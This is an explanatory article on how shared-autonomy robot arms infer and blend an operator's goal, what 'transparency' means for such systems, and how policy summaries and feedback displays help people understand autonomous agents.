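# Transparency in shared autonomy and summaries of agent behaviour: two ways of explaining autonomous agents to people

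## What is shared autonomy, and what is a policy summary?

In shared autonomy, a person's commands and a machine's own decisions jointly control a system, such as a robot arm or a wheelchair. A policy summary is a small selection or description of an autonomous agent's behaviour, meant to show people how the agent acts without making them watch everything it did. In both cases, people depend on software whose workings they cannot see.

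In one example, a woman steers an assistive robot arm with a joystick. She wants a tissue from a box that stands close to a cup, and the arm has begun to help. It is moving roughly the right way, but the same movement could also end at the cup, so she does not know whether she can let go of the stick. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this situation as motivation. In a second example, a man must choose between two trained agents, such as two driving programs, each with hundreds of hours of recorded driving. He cannot watch it all, and an hour picked at random may show a car standing in traffic.

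### How a person and a robot share control

Shared autonomy predates the term. In 1963 Goertz described manipulators for handling radioactive material that could turn a crank even when the operator's movements were imprecise. *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2012) counts this among the earliest examples of a machine assisting with remote control. *Shared Control/Autonomy* (Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues) traces the term "shared control" to NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in the early 1970s and "shared autonomy" to ROTEX, a German space-robot experiment of the early 1990s. Operators could not steer a robot in space directly because signals took too long to reach it, and they could not yet rely on it to work alone. Assistive robotics has since become the most common application, accounting for 49 of the 195 papers from 2020 to 2024 that Hagenow and colleagues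 reviewed.

Researchers have never settled on how to use the terms "shared control" and "shared autonomy". In *Autonomy in Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Selvaggio, Cognetti and colleagues (2021) proposed keeping "shared control" for systems in which the person sets how much the machine contributes, and "shared autonomy" for systems that adjust their own contribution. Hagenow and colleagues use the terms interchangeably.

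In a shared-autonomy system, the operator chooses the goal and the system takes over part of the steering. In *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, for example, Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026) gave participants a robot arm with seven joints and a game controller. One stick moved the hand across the table and the other moved it up and down. Steering such an arm by hand is slow and tiring. Letting the robot do the whole task would remove the effort, but it may also take away the person's sense of being in charge.

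It does so in a loop. The system starts with a list of candidate goals, usually the objects within reach, which a camera may supply. The operator does not announce which one she wants. The robot has to infer it from her input, and for this it keeps a belief, meaning a probability for each goal on the list. Whenever she moves the stick, the robot updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

new belief in a goal ∝ probability of this push if that were her goal × old belief in the goal

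The sign ∝ means "proportional to". After multiplying, the robot rescales the results so that they add up to 1. *Probabilistic Human Intent Recognition for Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics* (Jain and Argall, 2019) combines several non-verbal cues using a recursive version of this rule, in which each new belief becomes the old belief at the next step.

The probability of a push comes from a model of how people steer. The one that Liu and colleagues use scores each push by how much closer it would bring the arm to the goal, minus a penalty for effort, and the push's probability rises exponentially with its score. Under this model, an operator who wants the tissues will probably push towards them but will sometimes push elsewhere by mistake.

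Suppose the tissues and the cup each start with a probability of 0.5. The operator makes a push that has probability 0.6 if she wants the tissues and 0.2 if she wants the cup. (These two figures need not add up to 1, because they describe the same push under two different assumptions.) Multiplying gives 0.30 and 0.10, and rescaling these to add up to 1 gives a belief of 0.75 for the tissues and 0.25 for the cup. After another such push, the products are 0.45 and 0.05, and the belief becomes 0.9 for the tissues and 0.1 for the cup.

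Each push has tripled the odds, from 1:1 to 3:1 to 9:1. But if she had wanted the cup all along and the robot had misread two clumsy pushes, she would need two equally strong pushes towards the cup to get back to even odds, and a third before the robot favoured the cup.

Next the robot computes its own command. The usual rule is to head only for the inferred goal, the one with the highest probability, which is now the tissues. The method in *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026) instead averages the commands for all candidate goals, weighting each by its probability. When one goal has a probability of 0.9, the two rules give almost the same motion. If two objects each had a probability of 0.5, averaging would send the arm towards the gap between them.

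The last step is blending, a weighted average of the operator's command and the robot's. Dragan and Srinivasa write it as (1 − α)U + αP, where U is the user's input, P is what the robot predicts the user wants, and α is a number from 0 to 1. Suppose the operator pushes straight ahead, giving the command (1, 0), but the tissues are about 37 degrees to the left, so the robot's command is (0.8, 0.6). If the two commands have equal weight (α = 0.5), the result is (0.9, 0.3). The arm moves about 18 degrees to the left of the direction she pushed, and the loop repeats from the arm's new position.

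The weight rarely stays fixed. Most designs give the robot a larger share of control as its confidence grows, and Liu and colleagues also increase that share as the arm nears the goal. In their system, the robot takes over completely when the operator releases the stick. Papers differ in whose share the weight stands for. An α of 0.9 means that the robot does nearly all the steering in the work of Dragan and Srinivasa and of Belsare and colleagues, but that the person does in the formula of Selvaggio and colleagues.

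### What the operator cannot see

In this loop, the operator sees the arm drift 18 degrees to the left, but she doesn't see the robot's belief of 0.9. If the robot had inferred that she wanted the cup, and the cup stood 53 degrees to the left, its command would have been (0.6, 0.8) and the blend (0.8, 0.4), a drift of about 27 degrees. She would have to tell these two motions apart by eye, though they differ by about eight degrees and her own push makes up half of each.

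Liu and colleagues describe two problems for an operator who can't tell whether the robot has understood her. She keeps steering even when it has, because she doesn't know that she can stop. When the robot has misunderstood her, she finds out only after the arm has clearly gone the wrong way, and then has more to correct.

In an early experiment, Dragan and Srinivasa asked eight students to grasp one of two objects with a robot that copied their arm movements. Some trials used "timid" assistance, which never took over fully, and others used "aggressive" assistance, which took over as soon as the robot's confidence in its prediction passed a threshold. Tasks took about 28 seconds on average, and those in which the robot predicted the wrong goal took 30 seconds longer than those in which it predicted the right one. Aggressive assistance was faster than timid assistance on hard tasks when the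 prediction was right, but slower whenever it was wrong. The researchers estimated that aggressive assistance saves time overall only if the robot is wrong in fewer than 16% of cases.

The students said assistance was good "if you can tell" that the robot was doing the right thing. Yet some of them followed the aggressive robot's motion without realising that they were no longer in control, and found that it matched their own intentions very well. When the robot's belief is correct, nobody notices any harm from its being hidden. Eight students is a small sample, but not unusually small for this field. Among the reviewed papers that tested more than two people, Hagenow and colleagues found a median of ten participants. The journal version of the work, Dragan and Srinivasa's *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013), lists legibility among the open challenges. Legibility is how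 readily an observer can tell a robot's goal from its movement.

Some errors come from the robot's list of possible goals rather than from its belief about which one the user wants. Bayes' rule divides probability only among the goals on the list, so a missing goal gets none. *Learning to Share Autonomy Across Repeated Interaction* (2021) gives the example of a user who wants to open a drawer, helped by a robot that knows only about a notepad and a roll of tape. The drawer and the notepad are both in front of the robot, so at first its help looks right. Then the user turns towards the drawer, the robot keeps pulling towards an object it knows, and the arm gets stuck between the two commands. The robot seems stubborn to the user, who would have to see the list of goals to understand why.

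### What an agent's policy is

The man with the two driving programs doesn't steer. He needs to know how each program behaves in general. The terms for describing this come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can.

An autonomous agent is driving a car that is a few hundred metres from its motorway exit. The *state* is the situation as the agent represents it, including the car's position, lane and speed and the traffic around it. An *action* is something the agent can do in that state, here taking the exit or driving on. The *reward* is a number the agent receives after each action. If it is −1 for every minute on the road, the quickest journey earns the highest total. The *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. A *trajectory* is a sequence of consecutive states and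 the actions taken in them, such as changing lane, slowing down and leaving the motorway. Because other drivers make outcomes uncertain, each action has a probability of leading to each possible next state. The states, actions, rewards and these probabilities together form a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of such problems.

The *Q-value* of an action is the total future reward that the agent expects if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. If the exit leads home in ten minutes, taking it has a Q-value of −10. If driving on means turning round at the next junction and arriving after 25 minutes, driving on has a Q-value of −25. Because Q-values depend on the agent's policy, they can differ between agents on the same stretch of road. An agent whose policy never turned round would expect a far worse result from driving on.

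*HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) contrasts the motorway exit with a choice between two city streets that lead to the same place in nearly the same time. Missing the exit means a long detour, while taking the wrong street makes almost no difference. The algorithm measures this difference as the gap between Q-values and uses it to pick which moments to show.

They also defined the task of summarising formally, as choosing *k* trajectories from recordings of an agent, each made up of *l* consecutive state-action pairs. The number *k* is a budget for the viewer's time and attention. They chose trajectories over single states because one second of a car's driving reveals very little. *Summarizing agent strategies* (Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne, 2019) adds a variant with no fixed budget, which looks for the smallest summary that meets some guarantee, such as covering the range of states. Short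 video clips suit a summary of a robot or a car, but a summary of an agent that gives investment advice might need text or charts.

The moments chosen for a summary determine what the viewer can learn about the agent. Amir and Amir point out that a viewer who sees a self-driving car only on an empty motorway won't learn what it does when another car cuts in. They compare their summaries to the videos that scouting agencies make of athletes. Those videos, they note, tend to show only successes, but a summary of an agent should include its failures too.

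### One decision or the whole policy, during the task or outside it

Most work on explaining automated decisions deals with local explanations, which cover one decision at a time. A global explanation describes how the agent behaves in general. Amir and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that recommends medical treatment. A local explanation gives the agent's reasons for prescribing a certain drug to a certain patient, while a global summary shows which treatments it would assign to patients in various conditions. A clinician who reads the summary learns what the agent would do but not necessarily why, so Amir and colleagues suggest adding local explanations to the cases in a summary.

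Some methods for classifiers, programs that sort items into categories, are also meant to give a global view by showing a set of examples chosen to cover different kinds of input. Amir and colleagues consider these methods insufficient for an agent that acts over time, because they don't account for rewards or for how one action leads to the next situation.

Explanations differ in timing as well as scope. A person who asks a robot why it turned left wants a local explanation after the fact. The man choosing a driving program wants global information beforehand, so that he can pick the better agent or decide how much to let it do alone. The woman at the joystick needs local information immediately, because she has to know which object the arm is helping her reach at that moment. She also has the least attention to spare. Belsare and colleagues note that users of shared control must interpret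 the machine while continuously giving it input, unlike people who receive explanations outside the control loop. An operator who studies a screen for five seconds stops watching the arm, whereas someone viewing a summary can pause and replay it.

### The mental model

Research on transparency in shared autonomy belongs to human-robot interaction, while policy summaries developed around reinforcement learning. Both aim to give people a correct mental model of the agent. A mental model is a person's working idea of how a system behaves, which they use to predict what it will do next.

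People are not good at forming such models unaided. Amir and colleagues cite earlier research which found that users' models of systems are incomplete and unstable, that people struggle to use them to predict what a system will do, and that they often confuse one model with another. Software makes this harder because an agent may represent the world in terms that no person would use. In 2019, Amir and colleagues hypothesized that summaries would help. *I Don't Think So* (2021), a paper on comparing agents, credited HIGHLIGHTS with helping people to understand what agents can do and to form mental models of them.

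People need to understand different things in the two cases. A driving program has its own reward and policy, and the viewer of a summary tries to understand that policy. The assistive arm, as Liu and colleagues observe, has no goal of its own, so its operator has to understand the robot's estimate of what she wants. That estimate changes with every push, and her pushes depend on what she thinks the robot has inferred. Her understanding of the inferred goal can therefore go out of date within seconds, whereas a viewer's correct understanding of a finished policy stays correct until someone retrains the agent.

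## What does "transparent" mean for a shared-autonomy system?

Engineers who want an operator to keep up with a shared-autonomy system usually say they want it to be transparent, but they do not all mean the same thing. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky used "suitcase word" for a word with several meanings packed into it. In *System Transparency in Shared Autonomy*, Alonso and de la Puente (2018) reviewed how researchers use "transparency" and called it a "suitcase-like word". The table applies five of the meanings they found to the assistive arm helping a woman reach for a tissue.

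| Meaning | The arm is transparent if … |
|---|---|
| Observable and predictable behaviour | she can tell that it is heading for the tissues and will stop at the box |
| A property of the interface | a screen beside the arm marks the tissues as the inferred goal |
| Explanation in words | a synthetic voice announces that the arm is moving left because she pushed that way twice |
| Mechanical transparency | she feels through the control what the gripper touches, and nothing else |
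| Traceability | an investigator can find out later why it knocked over the cup |

In one of the most common senses, a system is transparent if its behaviour is observable and predictable, meaning that the operator understands what it is doing, why, and what it will do next.

Even researchers who broadly agree on this can disagree about whether transparency is a property of the system or of the user's understanding. Wortham and colleagues, quoted by Alonso and de la Puente, define it as the extent to which users understand a robot's ability, intent and constraints. Theodorou and colleagues, also quoted there, define it as a mechanism that exposes the robot's decision-making. Suppose the screen marks the tissues, but the woman is watching the gripper and never looks at the screen. The system is transparent by Theodorou's definition but not by Wortham's. An engineer who follows Theodorou can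 stop once the screen works, while one who follows Wortham has to test whether operators understand the arm.

It is easy to confuse transparency as a quality of the interface with transparency as the operator's awareness. Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency*, a review for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, describes transparency as the operator's awareness of what an agent does and intends. But the example she cites, *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), defines it as a quality of the interface.

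### Three levels of information

Chen and colleagues, most of them at the US Army Research Laboratory, developed a model called SAT to specify what an interface should show an operator about an agent. It adapts Endsley's 1995 theory of how people stay aware of a changing situation. In that theory, a person perceives the elements of the situation, comprehends what they mean together, and projects what will happen next. For example, a pilot sees three enemy aircraft, works out their objective from their positions, and judges how likely they are to attack.

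The SAT model has three corresponding levels of information about the agent. An interface for the assistive arm could cover all of them:

- Level 1 is the agent's current state, goal and proposed action. The arm is 30 centimetres from the tissues, is moving towards them, and is doing half the steering.
- Level 2 is the reasoning behind the action and the constraints on it. The operator's last two pushes fitted the tissues better than the cup, and the arm is curving left to avoid the cup.
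- Level 3 is the expected outcome and its uncertainty. The gripper should reach the box in four seconds, and the probability that she wants the tissues is 0.9.

In Endsley's theory each level of awareness builds on the one before. Chen and colleagues do not require this of SAT, because an operator short of time may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome. The woman at the joystick is in much the same position, with a few seconds to decide whether to let go and little use for the geometry of the arm's path.

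The levels overlap. Chen and colleagues list an agent's past performance under both level 2 and level 3. In shared autonomy, the robot's belief is even harder to place in one level, because a probability of 0.9 for the tissues is part of the robot's current state, its reason for steering left, and a measure of how likely it is to be wrong. Chen and colleagues were designing displays for agents including the Autonomous Squad Member, a robot meant to accompany soldiers on foot, which receives instructions and plans how to carry them out. The assistive arm, by contrast, has to estimate the goal, so showing the goal on its level 1 display without the probability would make it look more certain than it is.

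Showing the probability raises a different problem, because people read extreme probabilities badly. Chen and colleagues point out that a rise from 0.95 to 0.99 looks slight, although the odds go from 19:1 to 99:1. On the arm's display, the push that earlier raised the belief from 0.5 to 0.75 would raise a belief of 0.9 only to about 0.96, and an operator watching the percentage might conclude that her push had hardly registered. Chen and colleagues tentatively advise using graphics or ranges instead of single numbers, based on research that they call far from clear.

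Alonso and de la Puente count building trust among the benefits of transparency, but Chen and colleagues say they do not expect trust to rise with transparency, since learning more about an unreliable agent should make a person trust it less. They want the information to produce calibrated trust, which matches how reliable the system is. If the arm has inferred the wrong goal, a good display should lead the operator to take back control. Chen and colleagues also expect the extra information to increase her workload, and later experiments on the SAT levels tested this prediction.

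### Information about the robot and information about the person

In 2013 Lyons proposed a different division, which Bhaskara describes in detail, based on whom the information is about. *Robot-to-human* transparency covers what the robot communicates about itself and its surroundings. Lyons divided this into four models that the operator needs: what the robot is for, what task it is doing and how far it has got, how it reaches decisions, and how it senses its environment. Suppose a robot locates emergency zones by combining satellite images with readings from ground sensors. A person who knows this can take over if someone has tampered with the sensors.

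*Robot-of-human* transparency covers what the robot communicates about its understanding of the person. This comprises the division of labour (who is responsible for which task and how much autonomy the robot currently has) and the person's physical, emotional and cognitive state. A robot that detects fatigue in its operator could alert her and recommend more robot autonomy, or take control if her condition made the task unsafe.

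Alonso and de la Puente say their review deals mainly with robot-to-human transparency. That would be a natural choice for most robots, but a shared-autonomy robot infers its operator's goal. In Lyons's scheme, that inference would fall under robot-of-human transparency, as would information about the operator's fatigue.

Accounts also differ on what this kind of transparency requires. Bhaskara says the robot has to communicate its understanding of the person. Alonso and de la Puente describe it as awareness of information about people, and they include algorithms for recognising intent whether or not the operator ever learns the result. An arm that infers with a probability of 0.9 that its operator wants the tissues, but displays nothing, would count as transparent under their description, although the operator would know no more than before. They do mention two systems from 2018 that reported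 the recognised intent to the operator, which is what matters for shared autonomy.

The robot should also show the person its estimate of her state. If a robot arm took more control because its operator seemed tired, without indicating this, she would notice only that the stick had become less effective, and might reasonably think it was broken.

### Mechanical transparency

Engineers who build exoskeletons and remote-controlled arms use "transparent" in a much more exact sense. An exoskeleton, a wearable robot, is mechanically transparent if it follows the wearer's movements without noticeable resistance. For instance, a rehabilitation robot may apply a force to start a patient's movement and then let the patient finish it.

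The corresponding ideal for remote control applies to *bilateral teleoperation*, in which the operator moves a handle, a distant arm copies the movement, and the forces on the distant arm come back to the handle. The operator should feel as though she were touching the remote object herself. Engineers express this with *impedance*, the ratio of force to velocity. Moving a hand through air takes almost no force, so the impedance of air is close to zero. A rigid wall does not move however hard anyone pushes it, so its impedance is infinite. A teleoperation system is perfectly transparent if

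impedance felt at the handle = force at the handle ÷ velocity of the handle = force on the remote arm ÷ velocity of the remote arm = impedance of the remote environment

For springs and masses, the ratio depends on how quickly the motion changes direction, so the two impedances have to match at every frequency. Lawrence (1993), in *Stability and transparency in bilateral teleoperation*, analysed a general design with four channels carrying force and velocity in both directions. He showed that proper use of all four is critical for conveying a task's impedance accurately.

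Signal delay can make such a system unstable as well as less accurate. Suppose the operator presses on a remote object that behaves like a spring, pushing back with 10 newtons for every centimetre of compression. She pushes in 3 centimetres and comes back out, always at 10 centimetres per second, and signals take a tenth of a second to make the round trip. At a depth of 2 centimetres, a real spring would push back with 20 newtons whether she was moving in or out. Through the delayed link, she feels the force for where her hand was a tenth of a second earlier. That was 1 centimetre on the way in, so she feels 10 newtons, and 3 centimetres on the way out, so she feels 30. The spring seems to resist her too weakly and then push back too hard, returning more energy than she put in. Over repeated contacts, the extra energy can build up until the handle shakes.

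Control engineers prevent this by making the system *passive*, so that it never gives out more energy than it has taken in. *Stability and Transparency in Mixed Reality Bilateral Human Teleoperation* (2024) describes two ways to do this. One is to transmit "wave variables", which combine force and velocity, instead of the two separate values. This guarantees passivity whatever the delay, but it can make the remote arm follow less accurately and reduce transparency. The other, which Hannaford and Ryu proposed, monitors the system's energy and adds damping only to remove a surplus, so performance suffers less. In the spring example, the damping would slow the handle on its way out. The operator would feel a drag that the real spring does not have, but the handle would not shake. Lawrence's paper provided tools for quantifying both performance and stability under delay.

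Alonso and de la Puente found that in 2018 there were many mature algorithms for mechanical transparency, but fewer and newer ones for making a robot observable, legible or explainable. Part of the reason may be that designers working on mechanical transparency have an equation to aim for. There is no equivalent formula for measuring whether an operator knows which object the arm is reaching for.

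### Going unnoticed and being noticed

The operator should not notice a mechanically transparent device, whereas an observable one has to draw her attention to what it is doing. Alonso and de la Puente list both meanings of transparency but do not discuss the conflict between them. In shared autonomy, the two conflict as soon as the robot helps. When the operator in the earlier example pushed straight ahead, the arm moved 18 degrees to the left. A mechanically transparent arm would have gone straight ahead, so any useful correction from the robot departs from mechanical transparency.

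The conflict is sharpest when the operator uses a handle with force feedback. The robot could nudge her hand to the left to show her which way it was steering. She would then know more about the robot's intentions but less about the remote object, because she could not easily separate the nudge from the contact force she felt through the same handle. Devices of this kind are common in this research. Of the 195 papers that Hagenow and colleagues reviewed, 44 used haptic input, which works through touch.

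In *Trading Transparency for Stability*, Zhou and Li (2026) built a system in which the drawback of such a signal can be calculated. An operator uses a remote arm to open the door of a freestanding cabinet. If she pulls too hard, the cabinet slides or tips, and she may not notice through the robot's camera. The software uses the cabinet's weight and friction to work out how hard the arm can pull without moving the cabinet, and reduces any stronger command to that limit. For one cabinet, the limit was 26 newtons, including a safety margin, and opening the door took between 14 and 22. If the operator commanded 40 newtons, the arm would apply 26. Zhou and Li show that this is a form of blending. Here the robot's own command is zero pull, and its weight in the blend is (40 − 26) ÷ 40 = 0.35.

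The operator cannot see this reduction, so Zhou and Li added a force that pushes back on her hand as her command approaches the limit. They describe this as making the constraint "legible". Nothing at the cabinet exerts that force, so what she feels through the handle matches the remote object less closely. But according to their proof, the error in what she feels is zero while her command is well inside the limit and grows only in a band near the boundary. A designer can therefore keep the feedback accurate for ordinary movements and give up mechanical transparency only where the operator needs a warning.

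Delay also brings the two meanings together. In *Enhancing Shared Autonomy in Teleoperation under Network Delay*, Gülecyüz, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) studied a robot that gradually learns a task from an operator's demonstrations while sharing control with her. Because of the delay, she always reacts to what the robot did a moment ago, and their method accounts for this when it infers her intent. It also adjusts the blending to balance the operator's reduced confidence under delay against confidence in what the robot has learned. An extended version of the energy-monitoring method keeps the system stable. In an experiment with 12 participants, the researchers found improvements in the accuracy of the robot's predictions, task performance and the quality of what the robot finally learned.

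The paper's subtitle calls the method "transparency-aware", but these results concern how well the robot understood the operator, not how well she understood the robot. Understanding the robot may well get harder for her under such a scheme. If the robot's share of control grows as the connection slows, she most needs to know the inferred goal when the handle is least reliable as a source of information. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Assistance for Resilient Haptic Teleoperation over a 5G Network* (2026) uses a fixed weight instead, so the operator at least doesn't have to keep track of a changing one. It also tests the system on a live, congested network, whereas the two earlier delay studies it discusses introduced the delay artificially.

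### Records for people who were not there

The operator needs information while the arm is moving, but an accident investigator needs it afterwards. Winfield and Jirotka proposed that robots carry an "ethical black box", like an aircraft's flight recorder, so that investigators can work out how and why an accident happened and who is accountable.

In shared autonomy, such a recorder must log more than the arm's path. Suppose the arm knocks over the cup while moving 18 degrees to the left of straight ahead. The operator may have pushed straight ahead while the robot pulled left, or she may have steered left herself with no help from the robot. The motion is the same in both cases, so investigators could not tell from the path alone whose command caused the accident. They would need both commands, the weight the system gave to each, and the robot's belief at that moment. They would also need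 the list of candidate goals, in case the object the operator wanted was missing from it.

A standard from the IEEE, the professional body for electrical engineers, also treats transparency as traceability. Alonso and de la Puente describe the draft, then called P7001, which grew out of an IEEE initiative on ethical design. The initiative defined transparency as the property that makes it possible to discover how and why a system made a decision or, for a robot, acted as it did. An arm that displayed nothing to its operator could meet this definition if it kept good records. The draft addressed this problem by describing levels of transparency for different groups: users, certification agencies, accident investigators, lawyers and the general public. The same arm can therefore rate highly for investigators and poorly for its user. The IEEE has since published the standard as IEEE 7001-2021.

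### Does more autonomy mean less transparency?

Researchers have long ranked automated systems by how much they do without a person. Sheridan and Verplank proposed an early scale in 1978 to give NASA missions a vocabulary for this. Such scales run from a person who takes all the responsibility to a machine that decides everything and acts alone. Later versions separated who gathers information, who decides and who acts. Shared control usually falls between manual control and supervision.

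Alonso and de la Puente connect this ranking with transparency. At high levels of autonomy, they write, the operator may be unable to observe or predict much of what the system does, and may also become complacent and miss its failures. At low levels, she knows how the task is going because she is doing it, but keeping track of everything may overload her. They describe most of these effects as possibilities, but their summary table lists transparency without qualification as low for high autonomy and high for low autonomy.

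This claim rests on argument, since the review contains no data of its own. The five early experiments that Bhaskara describes do not test it, because they varied how much the agent disclosed rather than how much it did for itself. A proper test would involve changing the robot's share of control while keeping the display the same, and asking operators what the robot was doing. The nearest evidence is a small experiment by Dragan and Srinivasa, in which some students did not realise that the aggressive robot had taken over. This gives the claim limited support, because it concerns only whether people knew who was in control.

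For the inferred goal, simple geometry suggests the opposite, that greater autonomy makes it easier to see. In the earlier example, the arm's motions towards the tissues and towards the cup differed by about 8 degrees. Without the operator's push in the blend, they would have differed by about 16. Alonso and de la Puente suggest intermediate levels of autonomy as a remedy for the problems at both ends of the scale, but in this example the goal is harder to see at an intermediate level than at full autonomy.

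The claim also assumes that autonomy is a single quantity, which is disputed. In 2017 Kaber reopened the question of whether levels of autonomy are useful. Miller replied that they are only an attempt to reduce the many dimensions of human-robot interaction, while Endsley defended them with a review of their benefits. Two robot arms that each do half the steering illustrate Miller's point. One guesses which object its operator wants, while the other waits for its operator to name the object. Only the first operator needs to know what the robot has inferred. The level of autonomy is therefore a poor guide to what a person will fail to understand, even if it conveniently summarises how much work the machine does.

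Many newer systems change their level of autonomy during the task, so the operator has one more thing to follow. Methnani and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in charge here?*, surveyed research on these "variable autonomy" robots. They warn that a badly timed change can cause errors, conflicts over control and frustration, and may lead people to stop using the system. Even so, they found that most of the research overlooks transparency and explainability or does not consider them explicitly. They let the definition of transparency vary, and suggest that designers start from the mission of the human-robot team and then ask who needs the information, what that person needs to know, why, and how the system can provide it. For the woman at the joystick, the answers might be the inferred goal and a signal that she can take in without looking away from the arm.

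Hagenow and colleagues found some work on such signals, including a study in which touch feedback indicated how much autonomy the robot had and improved users' experience. The most common measure in the papers they reviewed was the NASA Task Load Index, a workload questionnaire. Other common measures included tracking error, effort, success rate and completion time. A system can do well on all of these while its operator does not know what it has inferred. Hagenow and colleagues call for more work on two-way communication between the person and the robot.

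## Do screens, speech and touch help operators see what the robot has inferred?

To let the operator know what the robot has inferred, a designer has to turn its belief into something she can see, hear or feel. Belsare and colleagues describe such feedback as a mapping from the belief to a signal:

z = φ(m, r; ĝ, b)

Here b is the belief, ĝ is the inferred goal, and z is the signal that reaches the operator. The designer chooses the channel m, such as a screen or a voice, and the richness r. *Sparse* feedback conveys only the inferred goal, while *rich* feedback also conveys the robot's confidence in the candidate goals.

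Suppose the assistive arm's belief is 0.75 for the tissues and 0.25 for the cup. A sparse display draws one box, around the tissues. A rich display draws a box around each object, labels them 75% and 25%, and colours them on a scale from green for high confidence to red for low. If another push raises the belief in the tissues to 0.9, only the rich display changes.

With sparse speech, a voice names the tissues once and then stays silent until the robot infers a different goal. With rich speech, it also gives the robot's confidence in each likely object. Long sentences are a nuisance to someone who is steering, so Belsare and colleagues had the voice mention only objects with more than 40% confidence. Since the probabilities add up to 1, it can mention at most two objects. If the tissues were at 0.75 and another object at 0.25, the voice would mention only the tissues, so their rich speech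 conveyed much less than their rich display.

### Four kinds of feedback on one robot

Researchers had built such displays before, but had usually tested one display on one system. Belsare and colleagues kept the robot's inference and blending fixed and changed only the feedback. They recruited 25 people on a university campus to steer a Kinova robot arm, with a tablet for the visual displays and headphones for the speech. Each person did two tasks in six conditions: steering without assistance, assistance without feedback, and assistance with each of the four kinds of feedback.

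In the shelving task, participants put sports drinks on the top shelf and mustard bottles on the bottom one. The sorting task was harder. Six objects stood close together on a table, and participants had to put a pasta box, a plastic bottle and a metal can into the right recycling bins, in that order.

The researchers took two measures from the robot's logs. The first, alignment, was the share of time that the inferred goal matched the participant's assigned goal. The second was the number of times the inferred goal switched during a trial. They call these switches "corrective inputs", although they are changes in the robot's inference, not movements of the stick.

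All four kinds of feedback raised alignment and reduced switching in both tasks, compared with assistance without feedback. There was no statistically significant difference between the four. This suggests that having some feedback matters more than which kind, although a study with 25 participants could have missed differences between them.

Participants' opinions varied much more. They rated visual feedback above speech, both for understanding the robot's plan and for trust. After each task they also chose the condition they preferred:

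| Condition | Shelving | Sorting |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 4% | 8% |
| Assistance without feedback | 8% | 4% |
| Sparse speech | 12% | 16% |
| Rich speech | 0% | 8% |
| Sparse display | 24% | 48% |
| Rich display | 52% | 16% |

Belsare and colleagues attribute the reversal to clutter. People liked seeing the robot's confidence in each object when there were few on the table, but with six close together, there were too many boxes and percentages to read while steering. One participant who had liked the numbers in the shelving task said of the sorting task, "I did not even look at the labels or the numbers." Some people preferred sparse speech because it let them keep their eyes on the arm. Others found rich speech very distracting, especially when the inferred goal kept changing.

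Trust rose significantly only with the sparse display in the sorting task, where the average rating was 5.52 out of 7, compared with 4.56 without feedback. Belsare and colleagues conclude that the effect of feedback on trust depends on the task. The evidence for that is thin, because the same display raised the average in the shelving task by almost as much, from 4.40 to 5.28, though that increase was not statistically significant. The researchers also write that rich feedback appeared to strengthen trust in the simpler task. Participants preferred the rich display there, but it did not raise their trust ratings significantly.

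Participants knew which condition they were in, which may have influenced their ratings. Someone told that the robot will give no feedback may trust it less for that reason alone. The whole session lasted about 75 minutes, so the study cannot show whether people would still look at the display after a month, or whether their trust would change once they saw the robot make many mistakes. Belsare and colleagues list longer studies, and studies with people who have motor impairments, as future work.

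The researchers also chose the possible target objects in advance and trained the robot's object detector on them, so the experiment did not examine what happens when the object a person wants is missing from the robot's list of goals. A rich display might be more useful in that case. In the earlier example of a user who wants to open a drawer, a sparse display would show a box around the notepad, and he would probably think the robot had guessed wrong and that he could correct it by pushing harder. A rich display would show boxes around the notepad and the tape but not the drawer, so he could see that pushing would not help.

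*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) describes a system that also lets the user correct the robot's model of the objects and what it can do with them. A large language model first predicts how the user's understanding differs from the robot's and explains the difference. The researchers tested the system on a wheelchair-mounted robot arm and on a simulated copy of it.

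### Why the same program infers the goal better

The inference program was identical in every assisted condition, so feedback could improve alignment only by changing how people used the stick. In the earlier example, an operator who wanted the cup misled the robot with two clumsy pushes, then needed three clear ones before it favoured the cup. With a display, she would see the box around the tissues after the first clumsy push and correct the robot at once, needing only two clear pushes.

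Feedback also helps when the robot has inferred the right object. Once the operator sees a box around the object she wants, she can let go of the stick, and the robot no longer receives stray pushes that it might misread. This would explain the smaller number of switches.

*Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy* (Hoegerman, Sagheb and colleagues, 2024) measured how displaying a robot's belief changed what people did. Online, 25 people watched the start of an animated arm's movement and chose whether to steer it towards a green square or let it carry on. In a laboratory, ten people steered a real arm to a green cube. Each participant did every version of the task twice, once with the robot's belief shown as percentages and once without. With the percentages, people online were more willing to let the robot continue, and people in the laboratory used the joystick less.

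Hoegerman and colleagues also conclude that people who see the robot's belief are more likely to step in when the robot is wrong. This is plausible, but their reported statistical tests compare the overall amount of input and do not separate the robot's right guesses from its wrong ones.

### The goal or the path

Belsare and colleagues conclude that showing the inferred goal is enough, but an earlier experiment suggests that it may not be. Brooks and Szafir (2020), in *Visualization of Intended Assistance for Acceptance of Shared Control*, gave 27 people an augmented-reality headset, which overlays graphics on the wearer's view of the room, and asked them to grasp four objects with a robot arm. One group saw no graphics. Another saw a sphere around the inferred goal whenever its probability passed 50%. The last group saw the sphere and a row of virtual grippers marking the robot's planned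 path.

The researchers measured the share of each successful grasp during which the participant gave no commands, as a sign of willingness to leave the work to the robot. The average was 33% without graphics, 39% with the sphere alone and 58% with the sphere and the path. Only the sphere and path together differed significantly from no graphics. Ratings of the robot's predictability followed the same pattern, at 2.22, 2.26 and 3.15 out of 5. Ratings of general usability did not differ significantly.

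Brooks and Szafir think people hesitate when the robot does something that looks wrong, even if it has the right goal. An arm may briefly move away from an object because one of its joints has reached its limit. A drawing of the arm's path explains that movement, while a sphere around the object does not.

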